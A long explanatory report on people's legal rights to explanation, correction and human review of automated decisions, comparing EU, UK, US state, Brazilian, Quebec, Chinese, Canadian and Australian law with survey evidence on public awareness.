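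The guidance is not law, and a company could answer every question in it in writing while its staff kept approving automated decisions without properly reviewing them. But the guidance helps people challenge such a company, because an organisation that cannot say how long its reviewers spend on a file, or what they can see, will struggle to persuade a court that their review is meaningful.

### What explanation people can demand

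People can contest a decision only if they know roughly how the organisation reached it. Article 15 of the GDPR lets them ask an organisation for their data and, if it makes automated decisions about them, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated check rated the customer a poor credit risk.

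The court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. The company could not satisfy this duty by handing over a complicated formula, because few people could understand one. It might satisfy the duty by telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different data.

Such an explanation would help Ruth a great deal. If the agency told her that it would not have sent the letter if her March wages had been £640 lower, she would know which figure to check. The explanation would help less if her changes of address had caused the flag, since she cannot change how often she has moved, but she could still argue that moving house is a poor reason to suspect someone of fraud.

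Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court ruled that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much to disclose. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

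In April 2026 the Dutch authority published draft guidelines on how to apply these principles. According to Hogan Lovells, organisations owe people two explanations under the guidelines. The general explanation, usually given before the decision, covers the kinds of data the system may use and the overall weight of each factor. The personal explanation, which people can request afterwards, covers the data used in their own case, the weight each factor had, and intermediate steps such as a score or a category.

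The draft says that explanations should start with a short layer that tells people about their rights, with more detail for those who click through. It also warns against words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found unclear. An applicant who reads "we may consider your payment history" cannot tell whether the lender did.

The draft allows an organisation to leave details out of an explanation to protect trade secrets or stop people gaming the system, but not to withhold the explanation altogether. The organisation must identify the particular interest at stake, not just a general concern, and tell the person that it has left something out and why. The consultation on the draft ended on 26 May 2026.

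### Sensitive facts that data reveal indirectly

The GDPR bans the use of especially sensitive data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A Lithuanian case known as OT made it much harder for a company to argue that a list of purchases is not health data if the company can use the list to guess who is ill.

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. OT, who ran such an organisation, refused to file a declaration. Readers can usually infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name is not in itself information about sexual orientation. In August 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in OT's case that data count as sensitive if somebody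 could learn a sensitive fact from them by comparison or deduction.

Later rulings extended the principle. In a 2023 case about Facebook's owner, Meta, the court said the ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that online pharmacy orders for medicines are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and the customer may be buying them for somebody else.

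On this reasoning, a European retailer that built a pregnancy score like Target's would be processing sensitive data. It would probably need each woman's explicit consent, and asking for it would defeat the purpose of the score, which is to detect pregnancies that women haven't disclosed. A broker that listed visitors to a heart clinic would be in the same position, even if some of the visitors were cleaners rather than patients. This protection applies even if no decision has been made that a person could ask someone to review.

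Almost any data can reveal something sensitive if examined closely enough. A surname can suggest an ethnic group, and a sandwich order can suggest a religion. If all such records were sensitive, a café would need a special legal reason to keep its receipts. Regulators are unlikely to pursue the café, but the rulings don't clearly distinguish its receipts from a retailer's score for how likely a customer is to be pregnant.

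### A right to reasonable inferences

Even with these rulings, a person may have no way to challenge an inference itself. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and data ethics at Oxford, argue that data protection law gives people fairly strong control over the data an organisation collects but much weaker control over what it infers from that data.

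In 2014 the Court of Justice held that a Dutch official's legal analysis of an application for a residence permit was not personal data, so the applicant had no right under data protection law to see or correct it. In 2017 it treated an examiner's comments on an exam script as personal data, but said that a candidate could not use the right to correct data to improve his answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that the court sees data protection law as a way to check what goes into an assessment and leaves the quality of the assessment to other laws, but no such laws exist for many private decisions.

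"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which invade a person's privacy or damage their reputation and are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable.

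For Ruth's fraud score, this would require more of the agency than Article 22 does. The agency would have to justify treating changes of address as a sign of fraud and report that only about a quarter of its flags were right. Both requirements apply to the whole system, so they would also protect claimants who never object.

The main objection to the proposal is that somebody would have to decide which inferences are acceptable, and people disagree about that. Insurers consider it reasonable to infer risk from hard braking, but many drivers would not. Companies would also have to document many predictions, most of them trivial, although the proposal covers only high-risk inferences, which reduces the burden. It is not law in the EU. The later SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings meet part of its aim by making companies explain influential scores, but a company can explain a score that is unreasonable.

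### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, regulates the system as well as the decision. It sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses, including software that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or essential state benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

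Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias. The evidence that awareness helps is weak. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning did not stop professionals from following a discriminatory model.

Article 14 is more specific about software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, unless the law exempts a police or border authority. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 21% of the most convincing false matches. If two reviewers made mistakes independently, they would both accept about 4% of such matches. The real figure would be higher, because two faces similar enough to fool one reviewer are likely to fool another.

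Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one still applies when an official makes the final decision, so it would address much of Metikoš's criticism of the Amsterdam rulings. Article 86 does not include a right to have the decision reviewed.

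The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval at the end of June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

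Article 14 is one of the delayed rules. It is less clear whether Article 86 is delayed too. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the delay also affects the rules that classify systems as high-risk. If a claimant demanded an explanation today, the agency would probably argue that the right cannot be used until December 2027.

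The same amendments weaken a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough. Digital Watch reports that organisations must now take measures to support this understanding but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

The AI Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered some of the worst cases, such as Robodebt's averaging formula. Article 22 of the GDPR covers simple formulas as well as language models.

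### The new British rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. The new articles permit most solely automated decisions, provided the organisation has certain safeguards.

A British lender therefore no longer has to prove that automation is necessary for a contract, or to obtain explicit consent. It can rely on its "legitimate interests", a general ground for using data that requires it to weigh its interests against the customer's. A public body still needs a ground such as a task the law gives it. A new ground, "recognised legitimate interests", lets organisations skip the weighing for listed purposes such as preventing crime, but they cannot use it to automate significant decisions.

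The old restrictions still apply to sensitive data. An organisation that uses such data to make a significant decision solely by automated means needs the person's explicit consent. Without it, the organisation must show both that there is a substantial public interest and that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Whether an inference counts as sensitive data has therefore become more important in Britain. If a lender infers from an applicant's shopping that she is ill, the strict rules apply only if that inference counts as health data. British courts may take account of the OT ruling but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided the case after the UK had left the EU.

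Article 22C lists the remaining safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the significant decisions it has automated, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This improves on the EU's version in one respect, because the same safeguards apply whatever legal ground the organisation relies on. Ruth would have these rights against a benefits agency as well as a bank.

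A decision is solely automated under Article 22A if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. One factor in judging this is how far the decision depends on profiling. Article 22D lets the government make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful. A minister could use this power to rule out approval by a single click, or to declare a fairly light check sufficient.

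As a result, most human review happens after the decision instead of before it. This may do little harm where mistakes are easy to spot and reverse, such as a wrongly refused phone contract. It is riskier for people who depend on a weekly payment, and for the many people who never object.

### The duty to inquire

When a British official signs a software recommendation, her involvement may be enough that Articles 22A to 22D don't apply to the decision. Even then, a separate body of law requires public authorities to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before deciding.

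In the leading case, from 1976, the House of Lords ruled against the education secretary, who had ordered Tameside, a council near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. Lord Diplock said that a court should consider whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps "to acquaint himself with the relevant information" needed to answer it.

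Suppose Ruth's caseworker signs the £640 demand after looking only at the gap between two records. Whether Ruth was overpaid depends on what she earned in March, and neither record is enough to establish that. The caseworker could easily have asked for payslips, so Ruth could argue that the agency had not made reasonable inquiries. She could make this argument whether or not the caseworker's involvement was meaningful.

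Her challenge might still fail, because courts largely let the authority decide how much to investigate and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Ruth would normally have to start her case within three months, and would probably spend far more than £640 on it. If she won, the court would usually tell the agency to decide again. The duty to investigate does not bind private companies, so a bank's customer could not use it.

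People can use public law to challenge a faulty system as well as a careless official. In 2020 the Court of Appeal heard the case of four working single mothers on Universal Credit, a benefit calculated by software that added up the wages they received in each monthly period. When a payday fell at a weekend, an employer might pay early, putting two months' wages in one period and none in the next. This made the women's benefits fluctuate wildly and could reduce them. The court held that the government's failure to fix the problem was irrational. No caseworker had misjudged the women's files, so reviewing each file would not have helped.

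### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a change in a similar direction to the UK's. It was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) sets out the Commission's wording alongside later amendments. Under the Commission's proposal, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the same three conditions as before, but a company could call automation necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

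| | EU law today | Commission's 2025 proposal | UK law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden, with exceptions | Permitted under conditions | Permitted with safeguards, except for sensitive data |
| Accepted grounds | Contract, law or explicit consent | The same three | Almost any lawful ground |
| Could a person have decided instead? | Relevant to whether automation is necessary for a contract | No longer a reason to refuse | Relevant mainly to some uses of sensitive data |

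The Commission argued that the change would give companies legal certainty, and businesses broadly welcomed it. Their view has some merit. Given enough time, a person could make almost any loan decision, so a very strict reading of "necessary" would make the contract exception almost useless. A person would not always decide better, as the research on bail judges shows, and customers would keep their right to human intervention after the decision.

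In *Beyond Simplification*, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warns that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. It also doubts that small businesses would benefit much, arguing that the package as a whole mostly helps companies with large data operations.

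The change from "forbidden unless" to "permitted if" probably matters less than EDRi suggests, since both versions allow the same three kinds of decision. It could still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions narrowly. The new test of necessity matters more. At present a regulator can ask a bank why its staff could not have made the decision. Under the Commission's version that question would matter much less, because the explanatory text would only require a company to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, without comparing them with a decision made by a person.

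In another part of the package, the Commission wanted to let organisations refuse or charge for a person's request for their data if the person was abusing the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Uber's drivers requested their data partly to challenge their dismissal and their pay. A company in Uber's position might have called that an abuse and refused, leaving the drivers with less evidence that software had decided their cases. The compromise text instead requires the organisation to demonstrate that the person intended abuse, for example by making a request only to demand money for withdrawing it.

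The member states soon turned against the change to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, reports that the Council of the EU's first compromise no longer contained it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's main points, including new rules on sensitive data in AI training, and mentions no change to Article 22.

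The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, and the two institutions cannot begin final negotiations until it does. In June, a joint draft from two of its committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then proposed many changes. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* of who had supported what.

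In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, an article by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split. The federation wants the package to go further, so it has an interest in presenting the delay as a problem. The Commission's wording could still return during the negotiations, but the Council opposes it. Until the institutions agree on a new text, the original Article 22 remains in force.

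## Rights to review in the United States and other countries

Article 22 of the GDPR combines several rights that laws outside Europe often grant separately. A law may entitle people to know that a decision about them was automated, to learn why they were refused or to correct the data used, but not to have the decision reconsidered.

Suppose Ruth applies to rent a flat. She needs 60 points, but the landlord's software gives her 41. It deducted 30 because a tenant-screening company's report on her lists the eviction of another woman with the same name.

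| Right | What Ruth gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She learns that the landlord uses software | She doesn't know about the eviction record |
| Explanation | She learns that an eviction cost her 30 points | The landlord need not change anything |
| Correction | The screening company deletes the eviction | This landlord need not look at her application again |
| Opt-out | A person considers her application instead | She has to ask in advance, and the person may read the same report |
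| Appeal | The landlord reconsiders | The software may do the reconsidering, using the same data |
| Human decision | A person decides before the landlord refuses her | The person may believe the report |

If the software had deducted the 30 points because Ruth moves house often, she would have no record to correct. She would need a person willing to consider her explanation that her last two landlords had sold their properties. In either case, the flat may be let to someone else within a week, and most of these rights take longer than that to use.

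### Notice and reasons

Australia will introduce a very limited form of notice on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by its Privacy Act will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make, and the kinds of personal information it uses. Ruth would receive no message about her own application, and such a notice would have done little for the people who received Robodebt letters. Ruth's landlord might not be covered at all, because the act exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. In 2023 the Australian government agreed that people should also be able to ask how an automated decision was made, but it did not include that right in the 2024 law that created the disclosure duty.

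Colorado has gone further. Its 2024 AI law was the first comprehensive one in any American state, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026), but the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 about housing, jobs, loans, education and public benefits, among other things. A landlord, for example, must display a notice that it uses software in these decisions. If the landlord refuses someone, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language.

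The Colorado law also covers many decisions that an employee signs, because the software only has to "materially influence" the result. However, it excludes activities related to fraud prevention, so it may not cover some of the fraud flags that have caused serious problems elsewhere.

Ruth may still not learn what went wrong from a description of the software's role. Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August would require the landlord to give its main reasons. The landlord could cite an applicant's "credit score and length of employment", but not simply its "internal standards". If it relied on a risk score, it would have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

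Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on a later draft, argues that naming a kind of data does not give people enough information to challenge a decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* gives the example of an employer that tells an applicant it considered "employment information". She could do much more if she knew the actual reason, that her record showed four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve. Ruth would learn little from "rental history", but if she read "an eviction in Denver in 2021", she would know at once that the landlord had the wrong woman.

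For decades, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give applicants they refuse the specific reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The act gives applicants no right to have the lender reconsider. It covers only credit, which generally does not include an ordinary lease, so it would help Ruth if a bank refused her a loan for the deposit but probably not if a landlord refused her the flat.

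### Correcting the record

The federal law that helps Ruth most is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers tenant-screening reports as well as credit files. If the landlord refuses her even partly because of such a report, the landlord must tell her which company supplied it and that she can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes. If she disputes something, the company usually has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify.

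The company's investigation has to be reasonable, but the act does not require a person to conduct it. The landlord doesn't have to wait for the result or reconsider Ruth's application. Congress gave job candidates slightly more protection, which it could have extended to tenants. An employer must give a candidate a copy of her background report before rejecting her over it, so she has a chance to point out a mistake before the decision.

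Ruth could also sue the screening company if it had been careless. Losing a flat is a concrete injury, so she would probably have standing to sue, which most of the class in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* lacked.

Colorado's new law lets people correct the facts behind a decision, but not "opinions, predictions, scores". Under the August draft, Ruth's word would be enough to establish a mistake if the landlord had got the data from someone else and had no documents to support it. The landlord would then have to repeat the decision with the corrected data, but could do so by running the software again. That would give Ruth 71 points and the result she wanted, so she would not need a human decision if the wrong record were the only fault.

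### Opting out in California and China

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. A business must tell people before it uses software to make a significant decision about them, such as whether to provide housing, and explain what will happen if they opt out. It must also let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, but it can choose which to offer. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt from both requirements if they only assess ability and do not unlawfully discriminate.

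People have to decide whether to opt out before they know whether the software will make a mistake. Ruth has no reason to suspect one before she applies, and if opting out means waiting for a busy employee, she may lose the flat to somebody who accepted the automated check. An appeal would suit her better, because she would know by then that something had gone wrong.

The California rules are much narrower than Colorado's. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue by selling or sharing data. They also apply only if the software substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if an employee knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is a sensible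 definition of real review but, like Article 22, it leaves Ruth without a remedy if an employee considers the false eviction carefully and believes it.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their interests. They can also demand an explanation, and sue if the organisation rejects their request. Unlike someone using California's opt-out, Ruth could see the result before deciding whether to refuse it. But the law doesn't specify how quickly the landlord must respond or what kind of decision must replace the automated one. Presumably a person would have to take part, though that person might simply confirm the original decision.

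### Asking somebody to look again

In Colorado, people can ask for "meaningful human review" of an unfavourable decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, consider the available evidence, have authority to override the decision and not default to the software's answer. The state's 2024 law would have required human review on appeal if it was "technically feasible". Companies would have found it harder to refuse review on that ground than on the ground of cost.

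The August draft sets detailed requirements for this review. The reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers may not influence the reviewer, who may not use automated decision software. The company must record when the reviewer examined the case, what evidence was available and the reasons for the decision. If Uber had kept such records, the Amsterdam court could have used them to judge its staff's work, rather than relying only on a description of the procedure.

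But a reviewer doesn't always have to examine the person's circumstances. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card because her credit score is too low. The reviewer confirms the refusal after checking that the software worked as intended, and doesn't have to look at other evidence. In another example, a property company refuses to renew a lease because of rule violations that the tenant had been cleared of. The software had no record of this, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's proof.

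Ruth's case resembles the second example if she can explain what the software got wrong. If the landlord had told her only that her score was too low, she might ask for a review without mentioning the eviction, and the reviewer might treat her case like the store card case. How much a review helps her therefore depends on the explanation she gets beforehand.

The landlord could take 30 days to explain the refusal, and under the draft it would have another 45 to answer her request for a review. Even if she asked immediately, she might wait 75 days. The draft would require the landlord to suspend the refusal during the review "where possible". That could protect a tenant facing the end of her lease, but it would not help if the landlord had already let the flat to somebody else.

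Businesses and consumer groups both dislike the drafts. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to a presumption in the October version. Under that version, software is presumed to have influenced a decision if an employee saw its output and reached the same result. He argues that this penalises accuracy, since a good reviewer who works independently will often agree with good software. That is true, but a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the employee independently reviewed substantial information. Only the company can know what its employee looked at, so it seems fair to ask the company for evidence.

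Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude software that only applies criteria set by people, such as a fixed cutoff. This would exempt simple formulas like those that did so much damage in Australia and Michigan. EPIC, a privacy group, complains by contrast that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, so some details may change.

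People in Brazil can demand a review of a solely automated decision that affects their interests, but the law does not say who must conduct it, so a company may let software do it. The country's 2018 data protection law originally required a person to conduct the review. A presidential decree removed that requirement later that year. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it on the grounds that it would burden companies, especially start-ups, and interfere with credit assessment.

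An automated review could be useful if it checked something the first program didn't. A second program that compared dates of birth would find the mistake in Ruth's case faster than a clerk. But a company could simply run the same program on the same data, which would give her 41 points again. In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill that includes a right to human review of high-risk decisions, and sent it to the lower house.

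Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy law has required a company that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means to tell them so by the time it announces the result. On request, the company must also tell them what data it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. It must let them put their case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. These rights apply to minor decisions as well as serious ones. But the law does not specify how thoroughly the employee must reconsider, so a company might hear the person's case and change nothing.

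### A human decision before the harm

The US Constitution sometimes requires a hearing before the government acts. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City could not stop a family's welfare payments without first offering the family a hearing before an impartial official. The family had to receive the reasons in advance and could challenge the evidence in person. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing, partly because medical records usually settle such cases and recipients are less likely to be destitute than people on welfare.

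Due process can also give people access to the workings of software. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a claim over secret performance scores that could lead to their dismissal, because they had no way to check the scores for mistakes.

If an American public housing authority found Ruth ineligible because of a false eviction record, federal law would entitle her to the reason and an informal hearing. A private landlord who rejected her because of the same record would not have to provide due process.

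Some states require a clinician to make the decision before a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. California has required this since January 2025 under a law that forbids insurers to let AI make these denials. A 2025 Texas law prohibits using automated systems to make them, even in part. These laws also protect patients who don't know that the software exists.

Requiring a doctor to make the decision is not enough if the doctor has only 1.2 seconds to make it, as at Cigna. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires the medical director to review each such denial personally and exercise independent judgment. These state laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. Medicare Advantage follows federal rules, which already required a physician or another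 suitable professional to review medical denials when UnitedHealth was using nH Predict. If the plaintiffs are right about the pressure on staff, that requirement may have done little to protect patients.

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions when more is at stake. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must assess a system's likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests before using it, and assign it to one of four levels. Software can make decisions alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive binds federal departments but not private companies, so it would not cover a private landlord's decision about a tenant.

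A department can also require human review only for refusals. Canada's immigration department has used software to approve part of some routine visitor visa applications while leaving every refusal to an officer. This makes good use of officers' time, but the software may still influence them, because removing the easy approvals makes the remaining applications look suspicious.

### The federal challenge to state laws

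The American state laws have faced federal pressure. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department in an executive order to challenge state AI laws, and he criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or of losing federal money may persuade a state to weaken its law.

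Elon Musk's company xAI was also challenging Colorado in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's note from May, warned that the case could delay the new law too. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date for both Colorado and California.

### Who has to act, and when

| Law | Who must act first | Does the decision wait? | Must the reviewer be human? |
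|---|---|---|---|
| US due process | The government gives notice, then the person asks for a hearing | For welfare payments, yes; for disability benefits, no | An impartial official hears the case |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The person disputes the record | No | No |
| California's rules | The business gives notice, then the person opts out or appeals | No general pause during an appeal | Yes, on appeal |
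| Colorado's law | The person asks for a review | "Where possible", in the August draft | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
| State laws on insurance denials | The insurer | Yes, until a clinician decides | Yes |
| Brazil | The person asks for a review | No general pause | No |
| Quebec | The person asks to put their case | No general pause | Yes |
| Canada's directive, higher levels | The department | Yes, until an official decides | Yes |
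| China | The person refuses the automated decision | Not specified | Implied |
| Australia's disclosure duty | The organisation updates its policy | No | It gives no right to a review |

The laws that protect people from the start apply mostly to governments and health insurers. Tenants and job applicants usually have to challenge a refusal themselves after it happens, although a lost home or job can be as hard to recover as a missed benefit payment. One reason is that if every refused applicant could freeze a flat for 75 days, it would stand empty and other tenants would have to look elsewhere. A pause of two or three days would do much less harm and would give Ruth enough time to send her date of birth.

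### Rights for individuals or duties for operators

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess a system's impact. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the law that replaced it dropped all three duties and focused on telling people about unfavourable decisions. The change saves companies money but leaves people harmed by mistakes to do more of the work of finding them.

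Suppose 1,000 applicants lose a flat because the screening company matches people by name alone. If 12% of them complain, roughly the share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed in 2024, individual rights can correct 120 files. A duty to compare dates of birth would prevent nearly all 1,000 losses, including those of applicants who would never have learned why they were refused.

Duties on operators also have weaknesses. An operator can complete an impact assessment without learning much, as HMRC did when it rated the risk of wrong flags "remote". Regulators cannot inspect every system, and even a good audit will not reveal that a particular tenant, such as Ruth, was never evicted. Ruth knows she wasn't, and a right to be heard lets her say so. It also serves her interest in answering an accusation, which matters even if the software is usually right.

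Duties on operators and a right to appeal work best together. Operators who have to test their systems can find common faults, and people who can appeal will find some of the rest. But duties should take priority for errors that affect many people who don't know about them.

Both approaches depend on enforcement. Ruth can sue a screening company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the Colorado law gives her no new right to sue a landlord who ignores her request for a review. Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law's notice and review rules. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first budget year, the legislature gave his department an extra $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

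## Surveys of what people know and want

Most of these rights help only people who know about them and use them. In April 2025 the research firm Invior asked residents of the Netherlands what they knew about their rights. It did the survey for the Dutch data protection authority, which published the results a year later. According to PPC Land, Invior sent an online questionnaire to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel, and 1,480 (15%) completed it. Invior also held three online focus groups with 21 people in total.

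Given a list of rights in the questionnaire, 89% of respondents knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data, and 81% knew they could have it corrected or deleted. But 37% did not know they had a right to human intervention when software alone makes a serious decision about them. Focus group participants thought this right was important but had not known they could invoke it.

Invior also listed an invented right, the right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed they had it. This suggests that some of the people who chose the real right to human intervention were guessing. If everyone who did not know about the real right had a 37% chance of choosing it anyway, only about 41% knew about it, instead of 63%. That correction may be too large, because the invented right sounds rather like the real one, and somebody who half remembered Article 22 could easily have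 picked it. But recognising a right on a list is easier than remembering it after a refusal.

People also need to suspect that software was involved, or they have little reason to request their data. When Invior described someone who visits party-supply websites and then sees adverts for party supplies, 87% thought an algorithm was probably responsible. Only 39% thought so about someone who had been rejected for jobs by several large companies, and 36% about someone who had waited years for social housing without being invited to a viewing. The housing example came from the real case of a man named Jason, who requested his data and discovered that software had excluded him from viewings because it had miscalculated his income.

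### Who complained

Invior asked people whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about them that it could not explain. About 280 people, or 19%, said yes. The decisions they described included blocked accounts, refused loans, unjustified fines, rejected job applications and wrongly stopped benefits. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the regulator and 39% did not complain.

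Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could, and 27% did not know where or how. Clearer instructions in the refusal letter might therefore have helped up to 58% of them. Another 20% thought the matter was not serious enough, and 18% saw no point. Some people in the focus groups doubted that anyone would believe them. These percentages describe only about 110 people, and each could be off by nearly nine points through chance alone.

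The survey question was about unexplained decisions, whether or not software made them, although PPC Land at one point calls them automated. A bank clerk can also refuse a loan without being able to say why, and a company can give a plausible reason for an automated refusal. The complaint figures are therefore evidence of how people react to unexplained decisions in general.

The surveys probably also make people look more willing to complain than they are. Someone who joins a survey panel and completes a questionnaire about algorithms is probably comfortable with forms. Invior weighted the results by age and gender, but that does not correct for this. A person who reads little Dutch or rarely goes online may be missing from both the panel and the complaints. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, though an appeal usually takes more work than a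 complaint.

### What people in Britain and the United States ask for

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, has a better sample. It surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in October and November 2024, using a randomly recruited panel. Sixty-two percent of those invited took part, and 222 people answered by telephone, mostly because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk.

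Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of AI that predicts whether people will repay a loan. 93% knew about driverless cars, although very few of them can have seen one on a British road. After reading about the benefits software, 59% were concerned about it, up from 44% two years earlier, although the two samples differed somewhat. For both benefits and loans, about 60% worried that the software would not account for differences between individuals, a concern close to Binns's argument for human judgment.

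The survey also asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. The most popular answer was laws and regulations (72%), followed by procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%). Asked about the balance between accuracy and explanation, 37% chose the statement that "humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them". This was the most popular answer among people aged 55 and over. Those aged 18 to 34 more often said that an explanation is sometimes worth some loss of accuracy.

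Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) asked Americans more detailed questions about lending. The consumer organisation surveyed 4,073 adults from a randomly recruited panel in September and October 2025. The results depend heavily on the wording of each question.

| Wording | Type of question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Should consumers have "the right to opt out" of AI decisions "on major financial matters"? | Yes, no, it depends or unsure | 77% yes |
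| What would increase your trust? "A simple way to dispute or appeal AI decisions" | Choose any number | 50% |
| What would you want after an AI error? "A human should review the decision" | Choose any number | 48% |
| When could a company use your data? "A human is involved in any important decisions" | Choose any number | 37% |

Most Americans may want human review despite these results. In the question about errors, only 44% chose "Any necessary corrections should be made", but surely more than 44% of people would want a lender to correct a mistake that had led it to refuse them a loan. People who can tick several boxes often tick only one or two. The question also said that the AI had made an error, so there was less need for a review to find one. A yes-or-no question tends to overstate support, because people can agree to a right without having to weigh its drawbacks. Nobody told respondents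 that opting out might mean waiting two weeks for an answer.

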